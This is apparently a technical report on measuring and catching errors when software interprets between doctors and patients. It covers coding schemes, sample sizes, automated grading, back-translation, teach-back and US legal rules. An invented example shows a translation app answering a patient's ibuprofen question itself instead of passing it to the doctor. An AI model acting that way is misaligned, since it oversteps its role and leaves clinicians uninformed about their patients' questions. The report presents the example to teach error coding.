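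Refusal and silence also count as no output, with one error for each utterance the software fails to pass on. They differ from omissions because people can usually tell that nothing came through. These utterances must stay in the denominator, because otherwise software could raise its average score by refusing every difficult sentence. When a content filter blocked two of Kimi K2's translations in the leaflet test, Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported the failures but averaged the model's scores over only the 174 translations it completed.

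Summaries are harder to classify, because good interpreters shorten things too. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared 26 human interpreters with five commercial systems on simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. The humans were more likely to preserve the overall message by leaving things out selectively and restructuring, while even the best systems were more prone to distorting the meaning. A coder shouldn't penalize an interpreter for dropping a repetition, unless the clinician is assessing the patient's speech, as in a dementia test. But if software reduces a long story to "I have back pain", each lost fact that the doctor could have used is an omission, and the coder should label the utterance an unmarked summary.

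When software openly provides a summary, evaluators have to decide what belonged in it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on summaries of hospital records, separates whether a fact is important enough to include from whether the summary covers it. For a translated discharge summary, clinicians should decide which facts are important enough to include before anyone sees the software's version.

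Nápoles and colleagues coded open requests for clarification as accurate interpreting. The same rule should apply to software, with a separate count of how often it interrupts. But if the software questions a patient three times and gives the doctor only her final answer, the earlier answers count as omissions.

Some additions help the patient. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* objects to schemes that treat everything beyond the source document as an error, because patients often need explanations that the original lacks. This is a good objection for a leaflet meant to explain, but in a conversation the patient will assume that everything she hears came from the doctor. If the software makes clear that an explanation is its own, coders should record an open intervention and no error. If it doesn't, they should record an addition even when the explanation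 is true, although they can grade it insignificant and mark it as helpful.

If a patient asks a medical question and the software replies without passing it on, the doctor never gets the question. This counts as answering for a speaker, even if the reply is correct and labeled.

### An invented exchange, coded

A doctor is prescribing amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, through a voice app. The evaluators have the app's logs.

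| Line and direction | What the speaker said | What the listener heard, in English | Type | Content | Stage | Severity | Noticeable | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctor to patient | "Do you have any allergies, or take any medicines?" | "Do you take any medicines?" | Omission | Allergy | Capture | Potentially life threatening | No | No |
| 2. Patient to doctor | "No." | "No." | Accurate | – | – | – | – | – |
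| 3. Doctor to patient | "One capsule three times a day for seven days." | The same, after the app asked the doctor, "Seven or eleven?" | Accurate, with clarification | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4. Patient to doctor | "Can I take ibuprofen with it?" | Nothing. The app told the patient, "Yes, you can." | Answering for a speaker | Other (drug combination) | Translation | Moderate | Yes, by the doctor | No |
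| 5. Doctor to patient | "Come back if the fever isn't gone by Friday." | "Come back if the fever is gone by Friday." | Substitution, reversal | Follow-up | Recognition | High | Yes, by the patient | Yes, at line 7 |
| 6. Patient to doctor | "If it's gone?" | "If it's gone?" | Accurate | – | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Doctor to patient | "No, if you still have it." | "No, if you still have it. We open at eight." | Addition, helpful | Follow-up | Translation | Insignificant | No | No |

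The most dangerous error is in line 1, and the accurate "No" in line 2 makes it dangerous. The patient has said only that she takes no medicines, but the doctor believes she has also ruled out allergies. Coders shouldn't mark line 2 as an error, because the app passed it on faithfully. Instead, they should rate the severity of line 1 by what the doctor is likely to do with the answer.

One of Rabotin's scripted scenes works the same way. A clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had neither.

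The instruction in line 5 looks worse on the page than line 1, but it was odd enough for the patient to question. In line 4, the doctor could have noticed that the patient spoke and nothing followed.

The exchange has seven utterances and four errors. Three of the errors are at least moderate, and two of those remain uncorrected. A report that gave only "four errors in seven utterances" would give the missing allergy question the same weight as the error about the clinic's opening time.

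### What existing schemes miss

Translation researchers already mark errors in detail using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists its seven dimensions as terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Annotators highlight a faulty stretch of text and assign it an error type and a severity level, each of which carries a penalty. Omission and addition both come under accuracy. MQM classifies language errors in far more detail than any interpreter study does, but it suits written documents such as discharge sheets better than conversations.

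Its weakness for medicine is how it rates severity. *TQLite* (2026) used a prompt that defines critical errors as ones that inhibit comprehension, major errors as ones that disrupt the flow, and minor errors as ones that do neither. Changing "Take two tablets every six hours" to "Take two tablets every four hours" would be a minor error under those definitions, because the new sentence is clear and flows well.

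Other versions of MQM do better. Under the annotator instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), major errors include those that seriously change the meaning, so the Tylenol mistake would count as major. But a wrong clinic address might also be major, and many MQM studies have no higher level to separate the two. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the "critical" level because its definition often depends on context. That is reasonable for comparing translation systems on general text, but in a clinic, context usually determines how serious an error is.

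MQM also assumes that a translator has one text to translate, so it has no standard way to record that software answered the patient, that a daughter's words were attributed to her mother, or that the patient caught an error two lines later.

Patient-safety researchers have the opposite strengths. In *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether they arose at the input or output stage and graded their clinical significance as low, moderate or high. They tried the system on chatbots that answer patients' questions and on an AI scribe. They found 45 errors in 27 patient queries. Of those errors, 42% were omissions, and about a quarter had high clinical significance.

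*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same group, describes four types of output error: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. These categories work well for a scribe's note. But "wrong output" combines mistranslations, non-existent words and reversed instructions, which need different remedies. "Irrelevant text" makes sense for a scribe, whose job is to select, but an interpreter isn't supposed to decide what is relevant. Neither a chatbot nor a scribe carries messages between two people, so the direction of a message and the problem of answering for a speaker don't arise in the same way.

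The input stage is the most useful part of Hose's system for interpreting. In line 1 of the invented exchange, the app received only half of the question and translated all of that half. A hospital might prevent the app from missing the other half with a better microphone or by asking doctors to put one question at a time.

### Rules for counting

Evaluators should report errors both per 100 utterances and per visit, along with the number of utterances in each visit. Hose and colleagues' scribe results show how much the denominator matters. They found 66 errors across 11 patient visits, or six per visit. But the figures match those for one of the two products in Biro's study, where researchers and medical residents read each of the 11 scripts aloud twice, producing 22 notes. The scribe therefore made about three errors per note. Biro's other product made 61 errors, but 54% of them were omissions,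 compared with 83% for the product in Hose's paper, so results for one scribe don't describe scribes in general.

Coders should record every error in an utterance, not only the worst. Evaluators can then report both the total number of errors and the share of utterances that contain at least one.

Two bilingual coders should code everything independently, without knowing whether a person or a machine did the interpreting. They should work from transcripts in both languages, because a synthetic voice would reveal the machine. They should listen to the audio only afterwards, to check for misleading pauses. Their agreement should be measured before they discuss their differences.

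The design of *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* is a sensible compromise if there is money for only one coder per utterance. Two translators for each language trained together on six sets of instructions and then divided the rest. The same translator always graded the AI and professional versions of a section, though not consecutively, so a strict grader would be equally strict with both.

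Each coder should also write out what the interpreter ought to have said before grading an error's severity. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to score and correct machine translations of the same 30 German radiology reports. Their quality scores barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.078. Their corrected texts were much closer, with an average BLEU score of 83 out of 100 for word overlap. The BLEU score overstates their agreement, because they all started from the same translation and every word they left alone counts as agreement. Still, the radiologists often corrected the same mistakes. A written correction also gives two coders something more concrete to discuss than a numerical score.

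Finally, no average should be able to hide a serious error. *LQM* (2026), a scheme based on MQM, gives a minor error 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25, and calculates

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words),

with a minimum of zero. A 500-word discharge sheet with a fatal dose and no other fault scores 95. So does a sheet with 25 slightly clumsy phrases. If the sheet with the fatal dose were twice as long, it would score 97.5, although the patient would be in exactly as much danger.

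In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts used MQM to grade translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. One set of 30 passages averaged 79.9 out of 100 and contained 57 critical errors, nearly two per passage.

In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes "non-compensatory safety gates", under which good results elsewhere can't make up for a critical failure. In his hypothetical case, a Somali-language voice assistant for patients recovering from surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and that could be enough to stop its use. He describes the framework as untested. Even without a formal gate, evaluators can print every serious error in full beside the average score, so that a hospital can read what the software told the patient.

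### How many utterances a test needs

Software that makes no serious error in a small test may still make them quite often. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* clean utterances in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*.

LingualAI's test script had 33 lines. An app that got all 33 right could still have a serious error rate as high as about 9%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of lines tested. The California visits averaged 92 coded utterances, so a 9% rate would mean about eight serious errors a visit. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 utterances with no serious errors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

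Comparing software with interpreters takes many more. Suppose an app would cut the rate of moderately or highly significant errors from California's 2.1% of utterances to 1%. The number of utterances needed for each side of the comparison is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.021 and 0.01, the study needs just under 2,000 utterances, or about 22 visits, for the app and the same number for the interpreters.

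Even that is too few, because errors cluster. A patient who mumbles or a badly placed microphone can spoil one visit after another has gone perfectly. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of utterances per visit and *ρ* measures how alike utterances from the same visit are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With 92 utterances per visit and a *ρ* of only 0.01, each side needs about 3,800 utterances, or 41 visits. If *ρ* is 0.05, it needs about 11,000, or 119 visits. These values of *ρ* are guesses, and a pilot study should estimate the real one. The entire California study had 32 visits.

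A smaller test can still be worth running. A script full of allergies, doses and negations gives the software many chances to make a serious error, and one such error may be reason enough not to buy it. But the error rate on that script won't represent the rate in an ordinary visit.

### Whether a language model can do the coding

Having two people code several thousand utterances in each of six languages is expensive, so evaluators will want a language model to do it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports using models to flag possible errors for people to check, but not to produce the final count.

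According to Ding, a direct comparison by Korybski and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o didn't consistently reproduce trained evaluators' coding of interpreting errors. Almaghout and colleagues, at Apple, tested four newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, as MQM annotators. They used F1 to measure how much two annotators' highlighted errors overlapped. F1 is 1 if the annotators mark the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. The table gives the results for translations from English to German and from Chinese to English.

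| Kind of error | Two people | Best model and a person | Worst model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best model agreed with people about mistranslations as well as people agreed with each other, but every model did worse on omissions. If interpreters' errors are mostly omissions and software's are mostly substitutions, using a model that misses omissions to compare them will make the interpreters look better than they are.

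The human figures are low too, probably partly because the texts ran to several paragraphs, which gave annotators many small faults to disagree about. Short utterances from a clinic should be easier. The researchers switched reasoning off for two of the four models and kept it low for a third, so current models allowed to reason at greater length may do considerably better.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical output, found that they agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. High agreement can be misleading for interpreting, though, because serious errors are rare. If they occur in 2% of utterances, a model that never flags anything will agree with the experts 98% of the time. The review also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but 0.24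 when the concepts had been altered, and spotting altered content is most of an error coder's job.

Models are a little better at picking out poor translations when more than one radiologist has given them a low score. Seibold and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 to grade the 30 translated radiology reports. Neither model could reliably identify the reports that needed review when a low score from one radiologist was enough to put a report in that group. When at least two radiologists had to give a low score, the models ranked a report that needed review above one that didn't 79% and 77% of the time. Only eight reports met that stricter standard, so these figures are very uncertain.

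Omissions may be where a model can help most, because people also find them hard to catch. Biro and colleagues note that a clinician can recognize a wrong statement on the page but has to remember a missing fact. Lin and colleagues trained a program on clinicians' past summaries to predict which facts belonged in a new one, then used a language model to check whether they were there. This method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 when a language model also judged which facts were important. Clinicians made the final decision in both cases.

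Interpreting evaluators could work in the same way, with a model proposing errors and two bilingual coders accepting or rejecting them. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI suggestions and 0.5 without. Some of the extra marks may be false alarms. The coders should therefore have the same AI help when reviewing the interpreters' work as when reviewing the software's, or the side reviewed with more help will seem to have more errors.

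Using a model alone to check for errors would also weaken any claim that software made no serious ones. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), a version of Llama 3 trained for the task found 69% of negation errors and 72% of confusions between left and right. If a model catches only 69% of serious errors and finds none in 300 utterances, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/300, or 1%, to 3/(0.69 × 300), or about 1.4%. Evaluators can estimate the share a model catches in their own language and clinic by planting known errors in the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

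## Catching an error before it affects care

A patient who hasn't been told to stop her tablets if she gets a rash is not in danger yet, and someone can still notice the omission before she goes home. Who can notice it depends on where the error arose. The doctor can check only the English, while the patient can check only the Spanish. Software can compare the two in seconds, but not always reliably.

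### Reading the transcript

Many translation apps show speakers a transcript of what they just said. If the doctor says "rash" and the screen shows "rush", she can repeat the sentence.

Brandenberger and colleagues tested this check with Google Translate's conversation mode. They published the results in 2025 but ran the tests in early 2023, so the version they tested is now old. In each of five languages, a professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a fever and a respiratory infection, and a clinician played the doctor. They worked through 109 passages. If the transcript of a speaker's own words was wrong, the speaker repeated the passage up to twice.

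| Language | Passages misinterpreted at first | Found and corrected | Found but not corrected | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| All five | 89 | 39 | 16 | 34 |

The check caught 62% of the misinterpretations, and repeating the passage cut the share of wrong passages from 16% to 9%. It reportedly caught every misinterpretation that came from wrongly registered words or misunderstood syntax in the speaker's language. But the testers were fluent in both languages, and their only task was to test the app. A parent holding a feverish child would probably miss some of the mistakes they caught.

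The 34 misinterpretations that nobody found arose later, during translation. The app translates from the transcript, so a translation error doesn't change the transcript. A parent who said in French that her son was very congested (*il est vraiment enrhumé*) would have seen her words correctly transcribed on the screen, but the app translated them into English as "really pissed off". In a real visit, the parent could read only the correct French transcript and the doctor only the incorrect English translation.

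A doctor would probably question that sentence, or the "traffic jam" the app produced for congestion in three of the languages. The Spanish errors were less obvious. Most of the ones the check missed involved *si*, which the app could take as either "yes" or "if".

The check also did worse with medical vocabulary. It found 40 of the 57 misinterpretations in passages of everyday language (70%), but only 13 of the 29 in passages with medical terms (45%). A speaker who sees that the app has recorded a medical term correctly still can't tell if it has mistranslated the term.

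Repeating passages could add between two and four minutes of waiting to a routine visit. If each uncorrected passage took both permitted repeats, the speakers needed between 71 and 110 repeats for 545 passages. At that rate, a routine visit like those in Seattle, with about 113 utterances, would need 15 to 23 repeats, each with LingualAI's delay of 9.7 seconds per message.

Some patients can't use the check at all. Brandenberger and colleagues point out that young children, people who can't read, and people who speak a dialect will face more errors. Dialect speakers who also read poorly are therefore at particular risk, because the app misrecognizes their speech more often and they can't see the mistakes.

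### Translating back into English

A doctor who reads no Spanish can use software to translate an app's Spanish output back into English. If the app had turned "rash" into *rasguño*, the back-translation would read "scratch" and the doctor would see the error. A transcript of the doctor's own words wouldn't reveal this kind of error.

Back-translation can also mislead. The return translation may add an error to a correct sentence or hide an error in a wrong one. If the app invented the word *rasho*, a model translating it back might well guess "rash", and the doctor would see a perfect match. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" produced a perfect back-translation.

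According to *INVAR-Agri*, back-translation scores agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. This may explain why findings about the method seem to conflict. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, cites recent results in which back-translation scores strongly matched human preferences for leading models, but also warns that errors in the two directions can cancel out. A hospital can use average scores to choose between products, but a doctor about to hand over a discharge sheet needs to know whether the sentence containing the dose is translated correctly.

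The main experiment with doctors used 2023 translation software, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a quality estimate, which is a program's guess at how good a translation is without a correct version for comparison. The estimate appeared as one of three labels, from "consistent" with the source to preserving "only some of the meaning".

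Back-translation was much better than quality estimates at exposing the dangerous errors. One sentence gave the doses of two antibiotics, and bilingual physicians had judged the error in its translation highly significant. Of the physicians with a back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the faulty translation, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence saying that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

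Over all 28 sentences, however, the quality estimate helped more. Mehandru and colleagues added points for right decisions and subtracted them for wrong ones, with more weight on confident decisions. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality estimate, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, and chance could easily explain the smaller change. Physicians with the quality estimate were better at accepting good translations. Back-translation may therefore have worked partly by making physicians more suspicious of all translations, good or bad. A physician who rejected all 28 sentences would have stopped the 13 inadequate translations but also withheld the 15 good ones.

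The quality estimate was sometimes wrong. Nine translations had errors that were at least moderately significant, and the program labeled two of them "consistent". The one translation with a life-threatening error, about epilepsy drugs, correctly got the worst label, but a fifth of the physicians who saw that label would still have given the translation to the patient. The researchers had told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them less cautious.

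Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with physicians and a current language model. The closest follow-up is by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, who tested 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of them safe to share and half not. They judged each one twice, first alone and then with one of four aids:

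- colored highlights on suspect Spanish words
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions and answers

To make the table, a language model writes questions about the English text, then answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. One question about the tablets might be "How many should you take?" If the answers are "one" and "two", the reader knows to check the number of tablets in the translation.

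| Aid | Correct decisions | Cases where a right decision became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The difference between the last two aids was not statistically significant. Highlights performed worst, presumably because they marked words in a language that the participants couldn't read. Explanations were about as popular as back-translation, but they more often led people to abandon a correct decision.

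Even with the best aid, participants got nearly a quarter of their decisions wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing. With every aid except the explanations, they were significantly worse at spotting bad translations than at recognizing good ones. The test may also have made back-translation look more effective than it is. Ki and colleagues used errors that researchers had deliberately inserted into good translations, so Google Translate was back-translating errors it hadn't made. In ordinary use, the same software often translates in both directions and may get a term wrong the same way each time, which could hide the error.

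Participants took a median of 15 minutes over the 20 examples, or about 45 seconds each, including their first judgment without help. That pace might be acceptable for a ten-sentence discharge sheet, but it would be far too slow for a live conversation.

### Automatic scores and second models

An automatic quality estimate takes almost no staff time, so it would be the ideal check if it worked on single documents, but the results from Seibold and colleagues are discouraging. When a translated radiology report that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable was compared with an acceptable one, no automatic method identified the worse report more than about 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Errors in the reports included translating *Mehrsklerosierung*, which refers to increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

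A score for a whole report also doesn't show where the error is. Seibold and colleagues therefore trained a program on radiologists' corrections to predict which short stretches of text needed editing. When more radiologists had corrected one stretch than another, the program ranked the two correctly about 70% of the time. Its predictions could show a bilingual reviewer where to start. They would be much less useful to a doctor who can't read the translation, as the participants who saw highlighted Spanish words found.

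A second language model could also grade the first one's work. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared several ways of finding errors in 15,493 passages that three models had translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Grading by a separate panel of stronger models worked best, and reviewing the 10% of translations the panel rated riskiest caught 81.6% of the major errors. Back-translation and disagreement between the translating models added little.

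If that result held in a clinic, a reviewer could check about nine of the 92 utterances in a typical California visit and find most of the serious errors. But the calculation also relied on language models to classify errors as major, so it partly measures agreement among models. The panel's grades were still the best signal when the researchers compared them with human judgments.

Models learn from much of the same text and may share faults, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared four models' translations of the same medical leaflets and found an average similarity of 0.946 out of 1. They argue that a model with a systematic fault would stand out from the others, but this is true only if the others don't share the fault. In their data, the two models that agreed most closely, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, also had the lowest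 back-translation scores.

A second model that receives only text also can't detect a mismatch between the text and what the patient said. If speech recognition turns "four days" into "ten days", the translation will accurately reproduce the mistake and the second model won't flag it. The patient could catch the mistake by reading her transcript, so her check works well alongside the second model's check of the translation.

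### Asking the patient to explain the plan

In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words and fills in whatever is missing. If the clinician asks when she should stop taking the tablets, a patient who never heard the warning about a rash won't mention it. Teach-back can catch that omission whether it came from the microphone, the translation or the patient's memory.

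Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of teach-back in a Dutch emergency department in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*. They interviewed 239 patients after an ordinary discharge and, in a later period, 244 patients whose nurse had added teach-back. The share with incomplete understanding of their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or reasons to return was 49% without teach-back and 11.9% with it. Two to four days later, the gap had narrowed, with shares of 53.1% and 34.1%.

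The largest improvement was in patients' understanding of which symptoms were a reason to come back. Without teach-back, 41.3% of patients who had received this advice didn't fully understand it, compared with 8.1% with teach-back. The rash warning is this kind of advice.

Mahajan and colleagues excluded patients who spoke too little Dutch, so their study can't show how well teach-back works through an interpreter. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge conversation of just over three minutes. It would take roughly twice as long with a consecutive interpreter, who has to repeat everything. According to the review *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026), teach-back's effectiveness depends closely on language and culture, and studies rarely check whether staff carried it out properly.

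The patient's answer also has to come back through the interpreter who may have made the error. Suppose the doctor said "every six hours" and the patient heard "every four". If she repeats "every four hours" and the interpreter translates it accurately, the doctor can hear the mistake. But a human interpreter who remembers the doctor saying six might assume she misspoke and say "six". Software could make the same change. Singh and colleagues explain that LingualAI uses the earlier dialogue to refine each new transcript. This should usually help, but it could change the patient's "four" to the doctor's "six". A test of teach-back through software should include cases like this.

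Teach-back checks only what the patient has understood. To check their own understanding of the symptoms, doctors have to summarize the history and ask the patient to correct it. The California patient whose interpreter reported chest pain he didn't have could have objected if the doctor had said, "So your chest hurts and you're short of breath."

Asking parents to demonstrate a dose can be quicker than asking them to explain it. Clinicians in a pediatric emergency department thought teach-back was the best method but took too long, according to *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department*, so the team switched to having parents demonstrate the dose. If a parent draws up the wrong amount in a syringe, staff can see the mistake without translation. In the iron overdose that Flores described, the pharmacist demonstrated the dose while the parents nodded.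 If the parents had demonstrated it instead and shown what they would measure it with at home, the pharmacist might have seen that it was a tablespoon.

### An interpreter on call

A human interpreter who follows the conversation can catch errors at any stage and in both directions. An interpreter might also catch mistakes clinicians make when speaking the patient's language, though interpreters in Flores's 2003 study often left those uncorrected.

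Singh and colleagues propose that LingualAI handle routine exchanges while certified interpreters supervise and take over when necessary. The app would call for an interpreter when:

- the decision is high-stakes or the conversation is emotional
- the software has low confidence in its output
- a term is ambiguous
- the doctor or patient asks for one

The researchers haven't tested this arrangement. It would work only if the triggers go off when they should. A doctor can recognize an emotional conversation, but neither she nor the patient has a reason to ask for help with a mistranslation that sounds right. The two dangerous translations labeled "consistent" in 2023 suggest that the software's confidence is an uncertain guide too.

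An interpreter who listens to every visit in full wouldn't need triggers, but the hospital would pay for both the interpreter and the app. If one interpreter supervises several visits at once, they won't hear most of what is said.

Calling an interpreter also takes time. Kwan and colleagues cite a 2003 study of an American outpatient clinic in which visits with some form of interpreting lasted 93.6 minutes, including waiting, compared with 82.4 minutes without. Clinicians spent 32.4 minutes on visits with interpreting and 28 minutes on those without. Kwan and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department that suggests video helps on these calls. In that trial, 74.6% of parents who had a video interpreter could name their child's diagnosis, compared with 59.8% of those who had a telephone interpreter.

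A person is not a perfect check either, as the professionals' errors in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* showed.

### When the error reaches the note

If nobody catches an error during the visit, it can end up in the patient's record. In the August 2025 test by Rabotin and colleagues, each AI scribe's notes contained more than half of the 20 scripted interpreter errors.

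| Scripted errors | Number | In the first scribe's notes | In the second scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| In interpreting the patient | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| In interpreting the clinician | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 (67%) | 7 (78%) |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| Additions | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

The most worrying error concerns black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. Both scribes recorded that the patient denied having them, although the interpreter had never asked.

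The overall rates fall to 45% and 55% if the black stools in both scribes' notes and the "no other hearing problems" in the first scribe's count as the scribes' inventions. The rates for omissions alone fall to 44% and 67%. The classification matters for deciding which product to fix, but the next doctor would read the same false denial either way.

The study didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes written by clinicians, and that comparison might have favored the scribes. A doctor who speaks only English would also have written that the patient denied black stools, because she asked the question and heard "no". She would probably have recorded most of the interpreter's errors in the patient's answers too. The first scribe, which officially supports Spanish, did better in two cases. The interpreter left out that one patient's cough came with wheezing and that another's rash had a yellow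 crust, but the scribe put both details in the notes, apparently from the original Spanish.

A scribe that processes both languages could therefore serve as a check on the interpreter, if it showed the doctor the discrepancy during the visit. Correcting the note without alerting the doctor is less helpful. When the interpreter changed a Tylenol dose from every six hours to every four, both scribes recorded every six. Rabotin and colleagues reasonably counted this as an error that didn't reach the note. But the patient had still heard every four hours, and anyone reading the note would believe she had received the right instruction. The second scribe also recorded a ten-day limit on using a steroid cream, though the interpreter had never told the patient about the limit. So the low rates at which errors in interpreting the clinician reached the note don't mean that those patients were safe.

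An error in the record can outlast the visit because the people who could have corrected it are no longer there. During the conversation, the patient may look puzzled or contradict herself, which can reveal the error. A specialist who reads "denies black stools" a month later doesn't see those signs and has a reason not to ask again. If other clinicians copy the sentence into their own notes, it will look like independent confirmation. The doctor who signs the original note is unlikely to catch the error because it matches the English she heard.

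There is little evidence on how scribes perform in such visits. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) reports that most published evaluations have examined mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward encounters. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), scribes wrote worse summaries for patients who switched between languages during the consultation.

Rabotin and colleagues used a human interpreter, so their study doesn't show what happens when one AI system interprets and another writes the note. The result would probably depend on what the AI scribe receives. If it gets only the interpreting app's English transcript, it can't recover the wheezing or the yellow crust, and it starts with every error the app made in interpreting the patient's answers. If it works from the audio in the room, it may recover some of what the app lost. But two products that use the same speech recognition may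 mishear the same word. If both turn "four days" of fever into "ten", the note will match what the doctor heard, and she will have no reason to doubt either.

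## Oversight requirements that follow from the evidence

Neither the doctor nor the patient can reliably catch an error that sounds right. A hospital therefore has to decide before the visit which conversations software may interpret and under what conditions, and the law only partly governs that decision.

### The American rule

The main American rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. It covers virtually every organization in the US health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025). The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, was up to date on July 20, 2026. Three of its duties bear on AI:

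- When a patient is entitled to interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter.
- When a patient is entitled to a translated document, the hospital must use a qualified translator.
- If the hospital uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex, non-literal or technical.

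Any one of the conditions in the last item is enough to require review, so a discharge sheet that gives a dose almost certainly needs it. A commenter on the draft rule described a state health department's website that had translated "the vaccine is not required" into Spanish as "the vaccine is not necessary". The Spanish was fluent and kept the "not", so a reader who saw only the Spanish had no reason to doubt it.

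The rule is harder to apply to live speech. eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. A speech pipeline fits this description because it translates a transcript, but an end-to-end speech model might not. In commentary published with the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the definition covers speech as well as writing. OCR's reading matters because it enforces the rule, but a vendor could still argue that "text-based" excludes end-to-end models.

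Even if the definition applies, a translator reviewing the output cannot correct a spoken sentence before the patient hears it, as they could with a discharge sheet. In one case OCR discusses, an ambulance worker has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help. It may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified human translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. The translator can do this only if the app kept a record of the conversation, and the rule does not require one.

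In an ordinary visit, the hospital must offer an interpreter, and the patient may decline. If she prefers to have an adult relative interpret, she must ask in private with a qualified interpreter present. The relative must agree, the hospital must document the arrangement, and relying on the relative must be appropriate. The rule has no such procedure for a patient who prefers an app. A hospital could offer her a choice between an interpreter in an hour and an app now, then record that she chose the app, although the rule also requires language services to be timely.

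The rule's definition of a qualified interpreter most naturally describes a person, because it requires demonstrated proficiency in both languages and adherence to interpreters' ethical principles. But a vendor might also argue that its software qualifies, since the rule specifies a "human" translator for reviewing machine translation and doesn't use that word for interpreters.

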